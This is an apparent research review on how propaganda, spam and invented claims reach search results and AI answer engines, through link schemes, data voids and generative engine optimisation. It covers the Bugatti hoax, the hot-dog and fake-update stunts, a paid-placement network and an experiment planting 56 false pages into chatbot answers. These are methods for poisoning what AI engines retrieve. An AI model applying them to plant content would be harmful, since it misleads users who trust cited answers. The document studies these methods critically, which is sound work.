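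A penalty is only one possible explanation for the low rankings. Google may simply have ignored the links, leaving the sites with little standing of their own. The Russian think tanks ranked just as low with the fewest links of any group, so a site could rank that low without a large link scheme. Google might also have demoted sites on a list, since the US State Department had publicly named all seven pseudo-think tanks in 2020. Williams and Carley point out that the difference matters. A list would miss new propaganda sites, while a penalty based on links might hurt small, innocent ones. Data from a single day cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody knows where the sites would have ranked without the links.

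The 2024 study offers some support for the idea that Google ignores many such links. Among 3,211 news sites, Carragher and colleagues found that the number of backlinks helped to predict search traffic for reliable sites but was almost useless for unreliable ones. They also recalculated PageRank for 93.9 million domains after deleting all links from suspected link schemes. Unreliable news sites lost about 10% of their score on average, and reliable ones about 2%. This suggests the schemes would give unreliable sites only a modest boost even in a search engine that counted every link. The figures are rough. The researchers identified suspected schemes by how many unreliable sites they linked to, which itself creates part of the gap. The data also recorded only whether one domain linked to another, not how many times.

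Poor links matter less when a page has no competition, a situation known as a data void. Over 99% of the links to Katehon, another of the seven, came from low-quality sites, yet one of its articles was in the top three results on Google, Bing, Yahoo, DuckDuckGo and Yandex for an antisemitic phrase about the Rothschild family.

### Old domains and respected hosts

A propagandist can also acquire links that other people made honestly by buying a lapsed domain, since other sites still link to it. Because Google scores quality mostly by site, the buyer can benefit from the previous owner's reputation until Google's systems adjust. This partly explains why AutoBait's operators wanted lapsed domains. Brown Brothers Media gained a similar advantage by buying titles that were still publishing. *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) found that several spam sites with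 high rankings had probably changed hands or been hijacked.

Hackers get the same benefit without buying anything. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining poisoned SERP*, describes a malware operation that added pages to other people's websites. One page, on a Canadian medical practice's site, ranked first on Google for a very specific kind of real estate agreement. A clinic has no authority on property law, so the page must have ranked first because of the site's general standing, the narrowness of the search, or both.

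Some respected sites carry content from outsiders. Publishers rent out sections of their sites to advertisers, which the SEO consultant Lily Ray compares to parasites feeding on a host. Other sites, such as LinkedIn and Reddit, let anyone publish. Ray told Confino (2024), in *It’s the worst quality results on Google I’ve seen*, that spammers moved onto such platforms after Google began ranking user-written content higher in 2023. When Google dealt with a complaint about dubious pages on a Harvard web address, it said the university was probably unaware of them.

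Search engines could stop this by judging every page on its own, but they would lose useful information. For example, no other sites link to a newspaper's report on an earthquake in its first hour, so the newspaper's record is the best available evidence that the report is sound.

### Speed and quantity

False pages can also rank more easily in the first hours after a news event, because searches surge before many pages exist to answer them and Google favours recent pages for such searches. Criminals were exploiting this by the late 2000s, when they filled the results for trending searches with pages that offered fake antivirus software. Rijo cites the security company Websense, which found malicious links in the top 100 results for 22.4% of the Google searches it tracked from June 2010, up from 13.7% in the second half of 2009. Few people look at a hundred results, so people would have seen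 the links in a much smaller share of searches. People who invent an event have a further advantage, because they can prepare pages before anyone else has heard of it.

Publishers with more patience can aim at many rare phrases instead of one popular one. Each phrase attracts few searches but has little competition. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) describes a man who built a cluster of websites, including google-bomb.com, to promote what he called the Children's Immortality Project. His pages turned up for searches where Google warned users that the results were poor. Some of the phrases, such as "weaponized artificial intelligence", later became popular subjects, and Google stopped showing the warning for them as competition grew.

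Each search phrase needs its own page, worded differently enough that Google does not treat it as a duplicate. If one page in 200 reaches the first page of results for its phrase, someone who writes ten pages will probably get none there, but someone who generates 2,000 with a language model can expect to get about ten. Google prohibits this as scaled content abuse, but the publisher needs only a few pages to stay in the results long enough to find readers.

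### The Bugatti that Olena Zelenska did not buy

According to Voice of America, hundreds of Russian news outlets reported on 1 July 2024 that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had bought a Bugatti sports car for €4.5 million. The story came from a French website, Vérité Cachée ("hidden truth"), and included a fake invoice and a video of a Bugatti salesman who did not exist. Bugatti said Zelenska was not a customer.

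Cercone (2024), in *No, Ukraine’s first lady didn’t buy a $4 million luxury sports car*, found that the website dated from 22 June, nine days before the story spread. Another article on the site began with leftover instructions to treat Trump and Russia as good and Biden as bad. The Insider (2024) ran the site's articles through several AI detectors, which classified all of them as AI-written except the Bugatti story, which The Insider attributed to a human author, "but not a very literate one". Such detectors make mistakes, but the result matches the pattern at DC Weekly, a site in the same network, where AI-written articles served as cover for the key stories.

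Corriere della Sera's *Olena Zelenska and the 4.5 million euro Bugatti bought with aid money* (2024) reported that people who searched Google for "Zelensky Bugatti" at the time got a page on MSN, Microsoft's news portal, as the first result. The false story therefore reached the top through a site with an established reputation, rather than the nine-day-old site where it began. Social media led people to search for the story. CNN's Mezzofiore reported that the video had about 18 million views on X in 24 hours. Hardly any earlier page could have connected Zelenska with a Bugatti, so the first reports had little competition.

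Copies of the story spread at the same time. Voice of America found that dozens of American websites that described themselves as local news published it. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted just under thirty articles about the story in one network of sites, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

These accounts include no count of how many people clicked on the MSN page. Corriere della Sera does not identify the article or say how long it stayed at the top of the results, and the Bugatti dealership in Paris published its denial on the first day. The millions of views on X are much better evidence of the story's reach than its Google ranking.

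### A Google update that never happened

In March 2026, search marketer Jon Goodey got a false claim to rank in search results without a propaganda network. He was using AI to prepare his newsletter when it invented a major update to Google's ranking system. Denis (2026), in *Search Tools Fight Spam and Fake News*, identifies the tool as Perplexity and dates the supposed update to 10 March. Goodey's checks caught the error, but he published the claim on LinkedIn anyway to see whether anyone would challenge it.

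Search Engine Journal's *SEO Test Shows It's Trivial To Rank Misinformation On Google* reports that Goodey's article reached the first page of Google for "Google March update 2026", and that Google's AI Overview repeated its claim as fact. Only a few commenters disputed the article. Other websites then published their own detailed reports on the supposed update. One described a "Gemini 4.0 Semantic Filter", though Google had announced neither the filter nor the update. A reader who tried to check Goodey's article against other sources would have found several that seemed to confirm it.

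Goodey published on LinkedIn, a respected site, and chose a fresh topic and a search phrase with little competition. He did not publish the same text on an unknown site for comparison, so nobody can tell how much LinkedIn contributed. He is also the source for the ranking. "Trivial" fairly describes how little work he did, but he chose an easy target. The established trade publications sensibly ignored the rumour, but this left few accurate pages for people who searched for the update. Google released a real update on 27 March, and anyone trying the same trick after that would have had to compete with reports about it.

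### How much spam gets through

Bevendorff and colleagues measured how often manipulation succeeds in product searches such as "best headphones". From August 2022 to September 2023, they repeatedly collected the top 20 results for 7,392 of these searches on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. They looked for affiliate links, which earn a site's owner a commission when a reader buys something.

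Only about 2% of pages in a large sample of the web had affiliate links. In the search results, the proportion was 29% on Startpage, 42% on Bing and 41% on DuckDuckGo. Some of that gap is natural, because people looking for product advice will find pages that sell products. A fairer comparison is a simple search engine with no protection against modern SEO, where 18% of results had affiliate links. Higher-ranked pages also had more affiliate links and more repetitive text on average, although neither could predict an individual page's rank.

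The researchers then sorted the most frequent websites in the results by type and classed 9% of those on Startpage as spam, compared with 23% on Bing and 31% on DuckDuckGo. Google's updates removed many spam sites, but pages full of affiliate links gradually became more common again between updates. By the end of the year, Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam than at the start, so the answer to the question in the study's title is not a simple yes. The researchers did find a decline in text quality, but they measured it by the variety of words in a page, which also falls when pages get longer.

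Google told Confino that the study covered only product reviews and did not reflect search as a whole. The objection is fair, and it is even stronger for disinformation, since propagandists seldom earn commissions on sales. Google has continued to fight spammers, however, and *User First Intelligence* (2026) records Google spam updates on 18 August and 24 September 2026.

In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) sampled search results they had collected from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex in January 2024. The searches were about 20 pro-Kremlin narratives in nine languages. Trained coders read 2,183 of the pages and judged that 18% supported the narrative. The proportion was 36% in Russian, 20% in English and 8% in Hindi.

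These figures do not show how much propaganda an ordinary user sees. The researchers deliberately searched for propaganda themes and worded about half of the searches as a propagandist would. They also combined results from four search engines, although earlier audits had found Google much better than the others at keeping conspiracy theories out of its results. A page can also support a narrative without being false or manipulated. One of the 20 questions was whether the United States strives for global dominance, and many writers with no connection to Russia would say it does. About a fifth of the pages from news outlets supported a narrative, and many of those outlets were mainstream and not on any list of propaganda sites.

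## How AI answer engines choose and repeat web pages

An AI answer engine reads web pages for its users, so a false page can influence people who never open it. Google puts its AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, above its ordinary results. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) reran 5,000 searches by real users and got an AI Overview for 51.5% of them.

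### From question to answer

Companies do not publish full details of their answer engines, but *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) described a general design that resembled Microsoft's Bing Chat at the time. A language model turns the user's question into search queries, a search engine fetches pages, and a model uses them to write an answer with citations. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, adds an earlier step in which the engine determines whether to search.

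If the model does not search, it answers from its training data, and a page published last week has no effect. Publishers have little control over whether it searches. Google showed AI Overviews for 93.8% of questions about members of the US Congress and their defeated opponents, but for only 8.1% of trending searches. Grossman and colleagues suggest that Google may show fewer overviews on trending topics because few sources have yet agreed on the facts. If so, this protects some readers in the first hours after an event, when false pages rank most easily.

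If the engine does search, a model rewrites the question as one or more queries. In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop*, the SEO consultant Lily Ray describes using a browser extension to watch a paid version of ChatGPT do this. When she asked about a recent Google update, the model added two specialists' names to its queries and limited some searches to their pages. Publishers cannot see these queries, but they can guess the likely wording and use it in a title. Readers without such an extension rarely see the queries either, so they cannot tell whether the engine looked for evidence against a story or only for more details of it.

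The search engine then returns pages. Links, old domains, respected hosts and rare phrases can help a page appear among them, much as they do in ordinary search. A Google spokesperson told ProPublica that AI Overviews "are rooted in our core Search ranking systems". Publishers can also keep Gemini from using their pages by blocking a bot called Google-Extended. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers that appeared regularly in Google's ordinary results, including the BBC, Reuters and *The New York Times*, all of which block the bot. Someone who reads Gemini's answer cannot tell that these newsrooms' reports were unavailable to it.

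Next, the engine selects the text the model will read. Aggarwal and colleagues gave their model the top five results, while other systems reorder the pages or summarise them first. A publisher can help by writing sentences that make sense on their own, such as a definition, a figure or a quotation. In the studies Martinez reviewed, the most reliable influences were how relevant a page was to the question and how early it came in the model's input. The reader doesn't see that order or the passages the engine left out.

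Finally, the model writes the answer. Publishers do not control the wording, but the model may adopt theirs. The answer reads as if one person wrote it, whatever its sources, and can sound more certain than they do. On debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption, 33.4% of AI Overviews opened with a yes or a no.

Citations should let readers check the answer, but they often don't fully support it. Martinez cites a 2023 audit of four engines in which the citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. The engines have improved since, but the problem persists. Ray cites a study, reported by *The New York Times* in 2026, in which AI Overviews were accurate 91% of the time, but the linked sources did not fully support 56% of the correct answers.

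AI Overviews display only three sources unless the user asks for more. In December 2025, hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, an AI Overview stated that Paul had won. It listed several sources, but the only one containing that claim was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

### Measuring visibility in an answer

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means shaping web content so that AI answer engines select, use or cite it. Aggarwal and colleagues coined the term and proposed a way to measure success. A position in a list no longer describes a page's visibility when one answer draws on several pages, so they measured how much of the answer cites the page and gave earlier sentences more weight:

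V(*c*) = Σ |*s*| × e^(−pos(*s*)/*n*) ÷ Σ |*s*|

The first sum covers the sentences that cite page *c*, and the second covers every sentence in the answer. Here, |*s*| is the number of words in sentence *s*, pos(*s*) is its position and *n* is the number of sentences. Pages cited together in one sentence share its words equally. The researchers then scaled the cited pages' scores to add up to 100%.

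Suppose an answer has four sentences of 20 words, and each cites a different page. By word count alone, each page has 25% of the visibility. The weights for the four positions are 0.78, 0.61, 0.47 and 0.37, which give the pages 35%, 27%, 21% and 17% when scaled to total 100%. If the owner of the last page rewrites it and the engine then cites it first, its visibility roughly doubles, from 17% to 35%, even though the answer gives it the same number of words. The other three pages lose that share between them. The formula measures neither accuracy nor clicks. The researchers assumed that readers pay more attention to the start of an answer, which they inferred from studies of clicks on search results.

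"GEO: Generative Engine Optimization" tested ways to make web pages more visible in AI-generated answers. For each of 1,000 test queries, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote answers from the top five Google results. A language model then rewrote one of the five pages, chosen at random, in nine different ways. An unaltered page had an average visibility of 19.3%, close to the 20% expected with five pages. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, adding statistics to 25.2%, and citing sources to 24.6%. Keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7%.

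The increase from 19.3% to 27.2% is a relative gain of 41% and the main basis for the paper's widely quoted claim that GEO can boost visibility "by up to 40%". Martinez complains that people often present this as a promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT. The experiment could not support such a promise, because every page was already among the five given to the model. Even the test on Perplexity, a commercial engine, used uploaded files instead of pages Perplexity had found.

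The gains went mostly to lower-ranked pages. When the researchers added citations to all five pages at once, the fifth-ranked page's visibility rose 115% and the first-ranked page's fell 30%. The researchers welcomed this as help for small businesses, but it would help a propagandist just as much if their page made it into the top five.

The most successful rewrites also make a page look better researched without requiring any research. Martinez points out that the experiment had no strong check on whether the added statistics and references were true. One rewrite credited a figure about Swiss chocolate to "The International Chocolate Consumption Research Group", a name that sounds invented. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later applied the statistics method to descriptions of 80 fictional products. An automated checker compared the numbers with each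 product's specifications and flagged all 80 descriptions.

### Whether GEO works on real engines

Grossman and colleagues doubt that GEO is dependable. On 7 and 8 December 2025 they sent 11,500 queries to Google's ordinary search and to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and recorded any AI Overview that Google produced. All three returned sources for 7,439 of the queries. The researchers compared the lists of sources using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pages two lists share divided by the total number of distinct pages across the two. It ranges from 0 for lists with no pages in common to 1 for identical lists. They also ran 100 of the queries twice to measure how consistent each system's results were.

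| Lists compared | Average Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| AI Overviews and ordinary results | 0.18 |
| Gemini and ordinary results | 0.16 |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | 0.11 |
| Ordinary results, same query twice | 0.78 |
| AI Overviews, same query twice | 0.66 |
| Gemini, same query twice | 0.46 |

Each list had about nine sources, so a similarity of 0.11 means that an AI Overview and a Gemini answer typically shared about two. So little overlap is surprising because Google makes both and builds AI Overviews on a version of Gemini. Grossman and colleagues conclude that a publisher will struggle to do well on several engines at once, and that chance strongly affects which pages appear in any one answer.

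But they did not rewrite any pages, so they did not test GEO directly. Their first argument also applies to ordinary SEO. Google's results overlapped even less with Bing's than with those of Google's own AI systems, and businesses dealt with that by concentrating on Google. The second argument applies more to someone who relies on one page than to someone who can publish hundreds and needs only a few to appear. Some of the study's other findings should encourage little-known publishers. The 1,000 most popular websites supplied 52.7% of the top results in ordinary search, but only 40.0% of the first sources in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini.

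*C-SEO Bench* (2025) tested methods for rewriting pages and found most of them largely ineffective. Placing a page earlier in the model's input, as traditional SEO aims to do, worked significantly better. The gains from rewriting also shrank as more publishers adopted the methods, as one would expect when pages compete for space in the same answer.

Measurements on commercial engines also vary widely. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) found that the confidence interval for a site's share of citations on OpenAI's SearchGPT was commonly 5 to 7 percentage points wide, and criticised the founding GEO paper for reporting no intervals. Averages over 1,000 queries should be steadier than one site's score. But a five-point improvement that a GEO company reports to a client may be noise.

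The best evidence that rewriting can still work on recent engines comes from Kong and colleagues. For each fictional product, they put an original page and five rewrites on a public website, each rewrite made with a different GEO method. All six versions had the same specifications and almost the same price. The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to open the six pages and rank them. A method called CORE came first far more often than any other, for 76% of the products on ChatGPT, 66% on Gemini and 68% on Grok, when chance would give 17%.

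In CORE, a language model repeatedly ranks the competing texts and revises the target in response until the target does better. The final rounds used ChatGPT's own rankings as feedback, which makes the ChatGPT result less impressive, but the scores on Gemini and Grok were nearly as high without that help. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the texts directly instead of opening the pages, usually ranked the CORE version last. The order in which the researchers listed the pages for ChatGPT also mattered, with CORE winning 74% of the time in one fixed order and 94% in the reverse order.

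Kong and colleagues gave the engines the page addresses, so they tested selection, not retrieval. Most of the studies in Martinez's survey also tested selection, and none of them found a technique that reliably made engines retrieve a page over time and across platforms. A propagandist can therefore expect clever wording to help a page once an engine has found it, but still needs a way to get it found.

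### One page about hot dogs

A page is easiest to find when it has no competition. In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, which had few visitors. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he recalls inventing a South Dakota contest and ranking himself first, ahead of imaginary reporters and real ones who had agreed to take part. Within 24 hours of the page going up, AI Overviews, the Gemini app and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude was not.

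Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* noted that Google's data on searches for the topic was a flat line, so hardly anyone would have asked about it. Google told the BBC that such data voids can lead to poorer results, and that it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing for them. The fix was still incomplete at the time of the Scientific American interview. Germain had also published a page about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping, and when the host searched for the subject during the recording, an AI Overview described two of the officers Germain had invented.

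Germain's success was hard to undo. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a page that ranked her first in a later contest in Paris, but the AI answer still named Germain. He thinks the main reason is that his BBC article and several blog posts had by then repeated his claim, even though the BBC article said it was false. If he is right, the debunking gave the engines more pages that connected his name with hot dogs. Neither reporter tested this explanation.

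### A network that sells placements

Most advertisers have competitors, so they pay for many articles. In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese network that publishes promotional articles for AI assistants to find. As a starting point, they invented a company and paid a generative engine optimisation (GEO) vendor to publish two articles about it. Two accounts posted them, one on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, and one on the news platform 360kuai.

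The researchers' software, GEOHunter, collected the names of other clients those accounts had promoted and searched the platforms for more accounts that named those clients. It counted an account as part of the network if it promoted several clients, shared titles with other accounts, or posted about a client within a day of at least two others. It then searched the new accounts for more client names and repeated the process. The search reached a third platform, Baidu's Baijiahao, through names first found on Bilibili.

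GEOHunter found 3,755 accounts. The researchers analysed the articles of 1,985 of these accounts and classed 466,357 articles as paid placements. They knew only that their own two articles were paid for, and inferred the rest. In a check of 72 accounts, a human judge agreed with the software on 92% of the accounts it had accepted. But the sample included only seven ordinary accounts, and the software had wrongly accepted five of them, so the network may include many innocent accounts. The network may also be larger than the count, because the search missed accounts that never put a known client's name in a title.

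The clients mostly sell ordinary products and services. Among placements for lesser-known brands, 36% promoted consumer goods, 17% health products, 14% financial services, 13% beauty and 13% education. The placements are covert advertising rather than political disinformation, though some make doubtful medical claims. An assistant cited one article that ranked a brand of quercetin, a food supplement, first for a "lung-clearing effect" supposedly 87% ahead of its rivals.

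The median Bilibili account has nine followers, so the articles are clearly not meant for followers. Many answer a shopper's question with a ranking that puts the client first. Such recommendation articles grew from 16% of placements on the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese assistants were adding web search. Their titles often repeat the search term or include the current year, which helps them match the queries an engine is likely to send.

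Tang and colleagues then put shoppers' questions to nine Chinese and American assistants and examined 1,580 pages that the answers cited. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of these pages. The share rose to 7.2% when copies on other sites were included, and to 20% when every page that named the client was included, though some of those pages were genuine coverage. All nine assistants cited the network only by this broadest count, because none of the pages that ChatGPT cited met the stricter tests. Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, relied on the network most, with 18% of its cited pages meeting the strictest test, and took many of its sources from Baidu's own Baijiahao.

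In a second test, on 14 other clients, eight assistants named the client in 52% of answers and a leading competitor in 68%. These figures cannot show whether the placements were effective, because the researchers had no similar brands without placements for comparison. Clients with more placements were not named more often. The study's summary says the results demonstrate that the placements are effective, but the body of the paper is more careful and describes them as associations.

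The source of a claim is clearer in some individual answers. For one bicycle brand, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles, many of them about a supposedly traditional hierarchy of "one king and four queens" with the brand as king. Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three answers about road bikes. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the brand's title to commercial promotion. The network also failed to hide bad news that was on the official record. When asked whether a stock-advice firm was reliable, the assistants mentioned its regulatory penalty in 19 of 25 answers, despite articles defending the firm.

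### How an error comes back as a source

An AI answer engine can repeat a false claim even when nobody planted it deliberately. In September 2025, Ray asked Perplexity for recent SEO news and read that Google had released a "'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update". She knew Google had stopped naming such updates years earlier. Perplexity cited two AI-written articles on SEO agencies' blogs. Other websites also carried the story, and in April 2026 ChatGPT and Google's AI systems were still explaining what the update had changed. When Ray questioned one model further, its answers seemed to acknowledge that the update had never happened.

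Ray describes a process she calls the AI slop loop. A language model invents a detail in an article, and somebody publishes the article without checking it. Automated sites seeking new material use their own models to rewrite it. An answer engine then searches for the subject, finds several pages that agree, and presents the claim as fact with citations. People and programs that rely on the answer publish more pages, which the engine can retrieve next time. Each rewrite has different wording and a different address, so the pages look like independent reports even if they all come from one mistake.

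This is a theory about how the story spread, and Ray did not trace who copied whom, but she saw parts of the process in her own experiment. In January 2026 she published an AI-written article on her blog about another imaginary Google update, which staff had supposedly approved "between slices of leftover pizza". AI Overviews repeated it within 24 hours and linked the pizza to a real episode from 2024, when Google had struggled with pizza-related searches. ChatGPT also repeated it but warned that it did not match Google's official announcements. Other sites picked up the article automatically, and Ray deleted it when people told her they had seen it elsewhere. Jon Goodey's false update spread the same way two months later.

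Ray argues that answer engines treat repetition as consensus. Her own test shows that a single source can be enough, because only her blog had published the story when AI Overviews first repeated it. Repetition probably matters more for how long an error lasts, since Ray could delete her article but nobody can delete every page about the "Perspective" update. Ray also says that such pages have entered the data used to train new models, which is plausible, but she gives no evidence. The loop can continue even if the pages are not in the training data, because an engine can retrieve them each time somebody asks.

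In July 2026 ProPublica described a fictional company whose website had misled Google's AI. Its reporters were investigating John Calce, a Texas businessman who had struggled for years to fund an oil refinery, when they looked up another company he had registered, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals. That company's website claimed more than 850 employees and storage for 28 million barrels of oil in six locations around the world.

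The reporters could find no trace of the executives, and the links to their LinkedIn profiles were dead. Other listings showed the company's Texas phone numbers as belonging to a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office. The site's code contained a leftover message telling its maker to request a missing feature "in your next prompt". The domain registration led to Hostinger, a company that sells an AI website builder for $2.99 a month. Calce's company was real, but everything on the website appeared to be invented.

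An AI Overview nevertheless described the business as genuine. When a reporter searched for an award that the site claimed to have won, another AI Overview listed Brownsville among the award's "recent notable recipients". The second answer is more worrying because somebody might search for the award to check the company's claims, and would get the company's own claim back as apparent confirmation. ProPublica did not report that other websites had copied the material, so the case shows an engine retrieving and repeating AI-written fiction but not the full loop.

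Google replied that there may be little good information to match such uncommon searches. Hostinger took the site down after ProPublica asked about it. A lawyer for Calce's refinery company said it had no connection with the site, which had used its office address without permission. Emails to the site's press contact bounced. The reporters never learned who made the site or whether it was meant to deceive anyone.

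## Searches that few reliable pages answer

Thomas Germain's page about hot dogs and the Brownsville company's website both covered subjects that hardly anyone else had written about. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data voids" for such gaps. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) defines them as search terms for which the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, his co-author danah boyd recalls reading forums in 2016 where people discussed how to beat Google by capturing terms that few others used.

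A page in a void needs little SEO to rank well because search engines rank pages against one another. Golebiewski and boyd give the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Bing and Google reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page was mostly filler from weather, property and directory services that generate a page for every town. Anyone who wrote a real page about the place and did a little SEO could probably have reached the first page of results. According to boyd, search engines at the time never notified users that too little information existed and just returned the best results they had.

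Reputation still matters when several people compete to rank first for a phrase that few pages use. In 2004 a company held a contest to rank first on Google for "nigritude ultramarine", a phrase that had not appeared anywhere on the web. SEO specialists flooded the web with the phrase, but Anil Dash, a well-known blogger, won by writing one post and asking his readers to link to it. Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019) found the post still in first place 15 years later.

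### Five kinds of void

Golebiewski and boyd expanded their report in October 2019 and sorted voids into five types.

Breaking news creates a void when many people suddenly search for a name that few pages mention. In November 2017 a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, a town that almost nobody had searched for before. People on several forums tried to blame antifa, the left-wing anti-fascist movement. They posted on Twitter and Reddit because they knew that search engines show posts from those sites when little else is available, and they used fake accounts to suggest the idea to journalists. Within hours Newsweek ran a headline that began "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders" and ended by attributing the claim to far-right media, but search results cut off the attribution. News coverage usually fills this kind of void quickly, though here some of it repeated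 the rumour.

Strategic new terms are phrases that propagandists coin and surround with their own pages before the public hears them. After the Sandy Hook school shooting in 2012, members of conspiracy forums began calling survivors and parents "crisis actors", according to a summary by the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe. The phrase reached national news six years later, after the shooting at a school in Parkland, Florida. CNN's Anderson Cooper asked David Hogg, a student there, about the theory to give him a chance to deny it. Viewers who looked up the phrase found material that conspiracy theorists had been producing for years.

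For the other three types, *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) repeats examples from the 2019 report. Outdated terms become voids when publishers stop using a phrase before the public stops searching for it. Search engines favour fresh pages, so whoever still writes about the phrase can change what it seems to mean. The example is "social justice", where activists and institutions published less and people who mocked "social justice warriors" published more. This example is debatable, since many people still use the phrase.

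A fragmented concept is a single subject that different groups describe in different words. In the summer of 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" brought up separate sets of pages about the same scandal. The sociologist Francesca Tripodi gives a similar example in a talk published in *Data Voids and Echo Chambers* (Tripodi and Moeller, 2025). Her search for "noncitizen voting rights Washington State" brought up government sites, while "illegal alien voter fraud Spokane WA" mainly brought up a newspaper article almost two decades old. She calls these searches informal examples, not a scientific test.

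Problematic queries are loaded questions that reliable publishers seldom answer in the same words. One example is "did the Holocaust happen?", which is close to the search that led Carole Cadwalladr to a neo-Nazi site in 2016. Historians had written a great deal about the Holocaust, but few of their pages addressed whether it took place.

The types overlap. The 2018 version of the report treats "black on white crime" as a problematic search term, while Guerra and colleagues class it as a strategic new term.

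### How people come to search for the term

A page in a data void has no readers until somebody searches for its subject, so propagandists also have to spread the search term, which they can do by mentioning it on talk radio or podcasts, or by adding it to Wikipedia. Hapgood's *Data Voids and the Google This Ploy* (2019), an article for teachers, warns students against searching for phrases such as "9/11 hoax". People who study the attacks don't use the word "hoax" for them, so the search mostly returns pages by people who believe the attacks were one.

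The best-known case is Dylann Roof, who murdered nine people at a Black church in Charleston, South Carolina, in June 2015. In his manifesto he wrote that the killing of Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager, had prompted him to search Google for "black on white crime". The first site he came to belonged to the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group. Roof's own account is the only evidence of how much the search influenced him. After the murders, news coverage supplied better pages for that search, and white nationalists switched to a new phrase, "white victims of crimes by blacks".

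Tripodi describes politicians and broadcasters who tell their audiences to do their own research rather than trust them or the media. She compares the effect to the "IKEA effect", people's tendency to value furniture more when they have assembled it themselves. Someone who finds a claim through a search may trust it more for the same reason, even if a broadcaster supplied the search term.

One of Tripodi's examples is "stop the steal", a slogan about supposed election fraud. Google Trends shows small rises in searches for it around the American elections of 2016 and 2018, and a peak before the 2020 election. In the days before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, Google suggested "steal rally" to people who typed "stop the", and the results directed them to the nearest rally. Google bases its suggestions on earlier searches, so when an audience searches for a phrase on a broadcaster's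 advice, Google can suggest that phrase to strangers. Tripodi says the promoters had tricked the search engine, but by then so many people were searching for the slogan that Google might have suggested it anyway.

### Fifty-six planted pages

A list of search results can look suspicious if it consists of obscure blogs and forum posts, but an AI answer hides most of these warning signs. Guerra and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi tested how often a single false page could get into an AI answer.

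The researchers invented 56 claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, with 10 to 12 for each of the five types of void. One claim was that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. Before publishing anything, they asked ChatGPT about each subject to confirm that the void was real. They then used ChatGPT to write a page of 700 to 1,000 words for each claim, including made-up details that would be easy to recognise in an answer. The airshow page credited a "Prof. Benji Nato" with discovering that red stands out best in humid haze.

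The researchers published the pages on three kinds of site:

- High-visibility pages went on a domain more than six years old, which had existing links and which Google indexed automatically.
- Medium-visibility pages went on new sites at GitHub Pages, a free hosting service, and the researchers submitted them to Google by hand.
- Low-visibility pages went on the same kind of new site, but the researchers left search engines to find them.

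After 25 days, the researchers questioned ChatGPT (using GPT-5.2), Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. They collected 504 answers, asking about each claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. Every question contained the planted term or claim, as if a propagandist had already suggested it to the user. For example, one question mentioned a visit to the airshow and asked why so many small aircraft were red.

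The planted page appeared in 156 answers, or 31%. The engine cited the page in 144 of them, repeated its content without credit in five, and only listed the link among its sources in seven. Without the low-visibility sites, the rate rises to 42.3%.

| Visibility of the site | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 38% | 78% | 52% | 56% |
| Medium | 43% | 14% | 30% | 29% |
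| Low | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Guerra and colleagues stress that visibility is costly, which is true of old domains, but submitting pages to Google is free. The medium- and low-visibility sites differed only in whether their pages had been submitted, and no unsubmitted page appeared in any answer. The whole study cost $1,080. An old domain helped greatly with Gemini but not with ChatGPT, although each kind of site carried different claims, which may explain some of the gap.

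The attack looks more dependable in the results for individual pages than in the average. According to the study's appendix, 33 of the 41 pages on medium- and high-visibility sites appeared in at least one of their nine answers.

Breaking news was the most successful type. Adding up the appendix's results gives 49% for breaking news, 33% for new terms, 29% for outdated terms, 27% for fragmented concepts and 19% for problematic queries. Only breaking news and problematic queries differed reliably from the average after the researchers adjusted for visibility and other factors. All nine answers cited a page claiming that green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi were coordinated political branding. None cited a page about governments using 5G towers to move people to the countryside, even though that page was on the old domain. Guerra and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a real,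 recent event makes a false claim easier to retrieve and that conspiratorial questions may make the models more careful.

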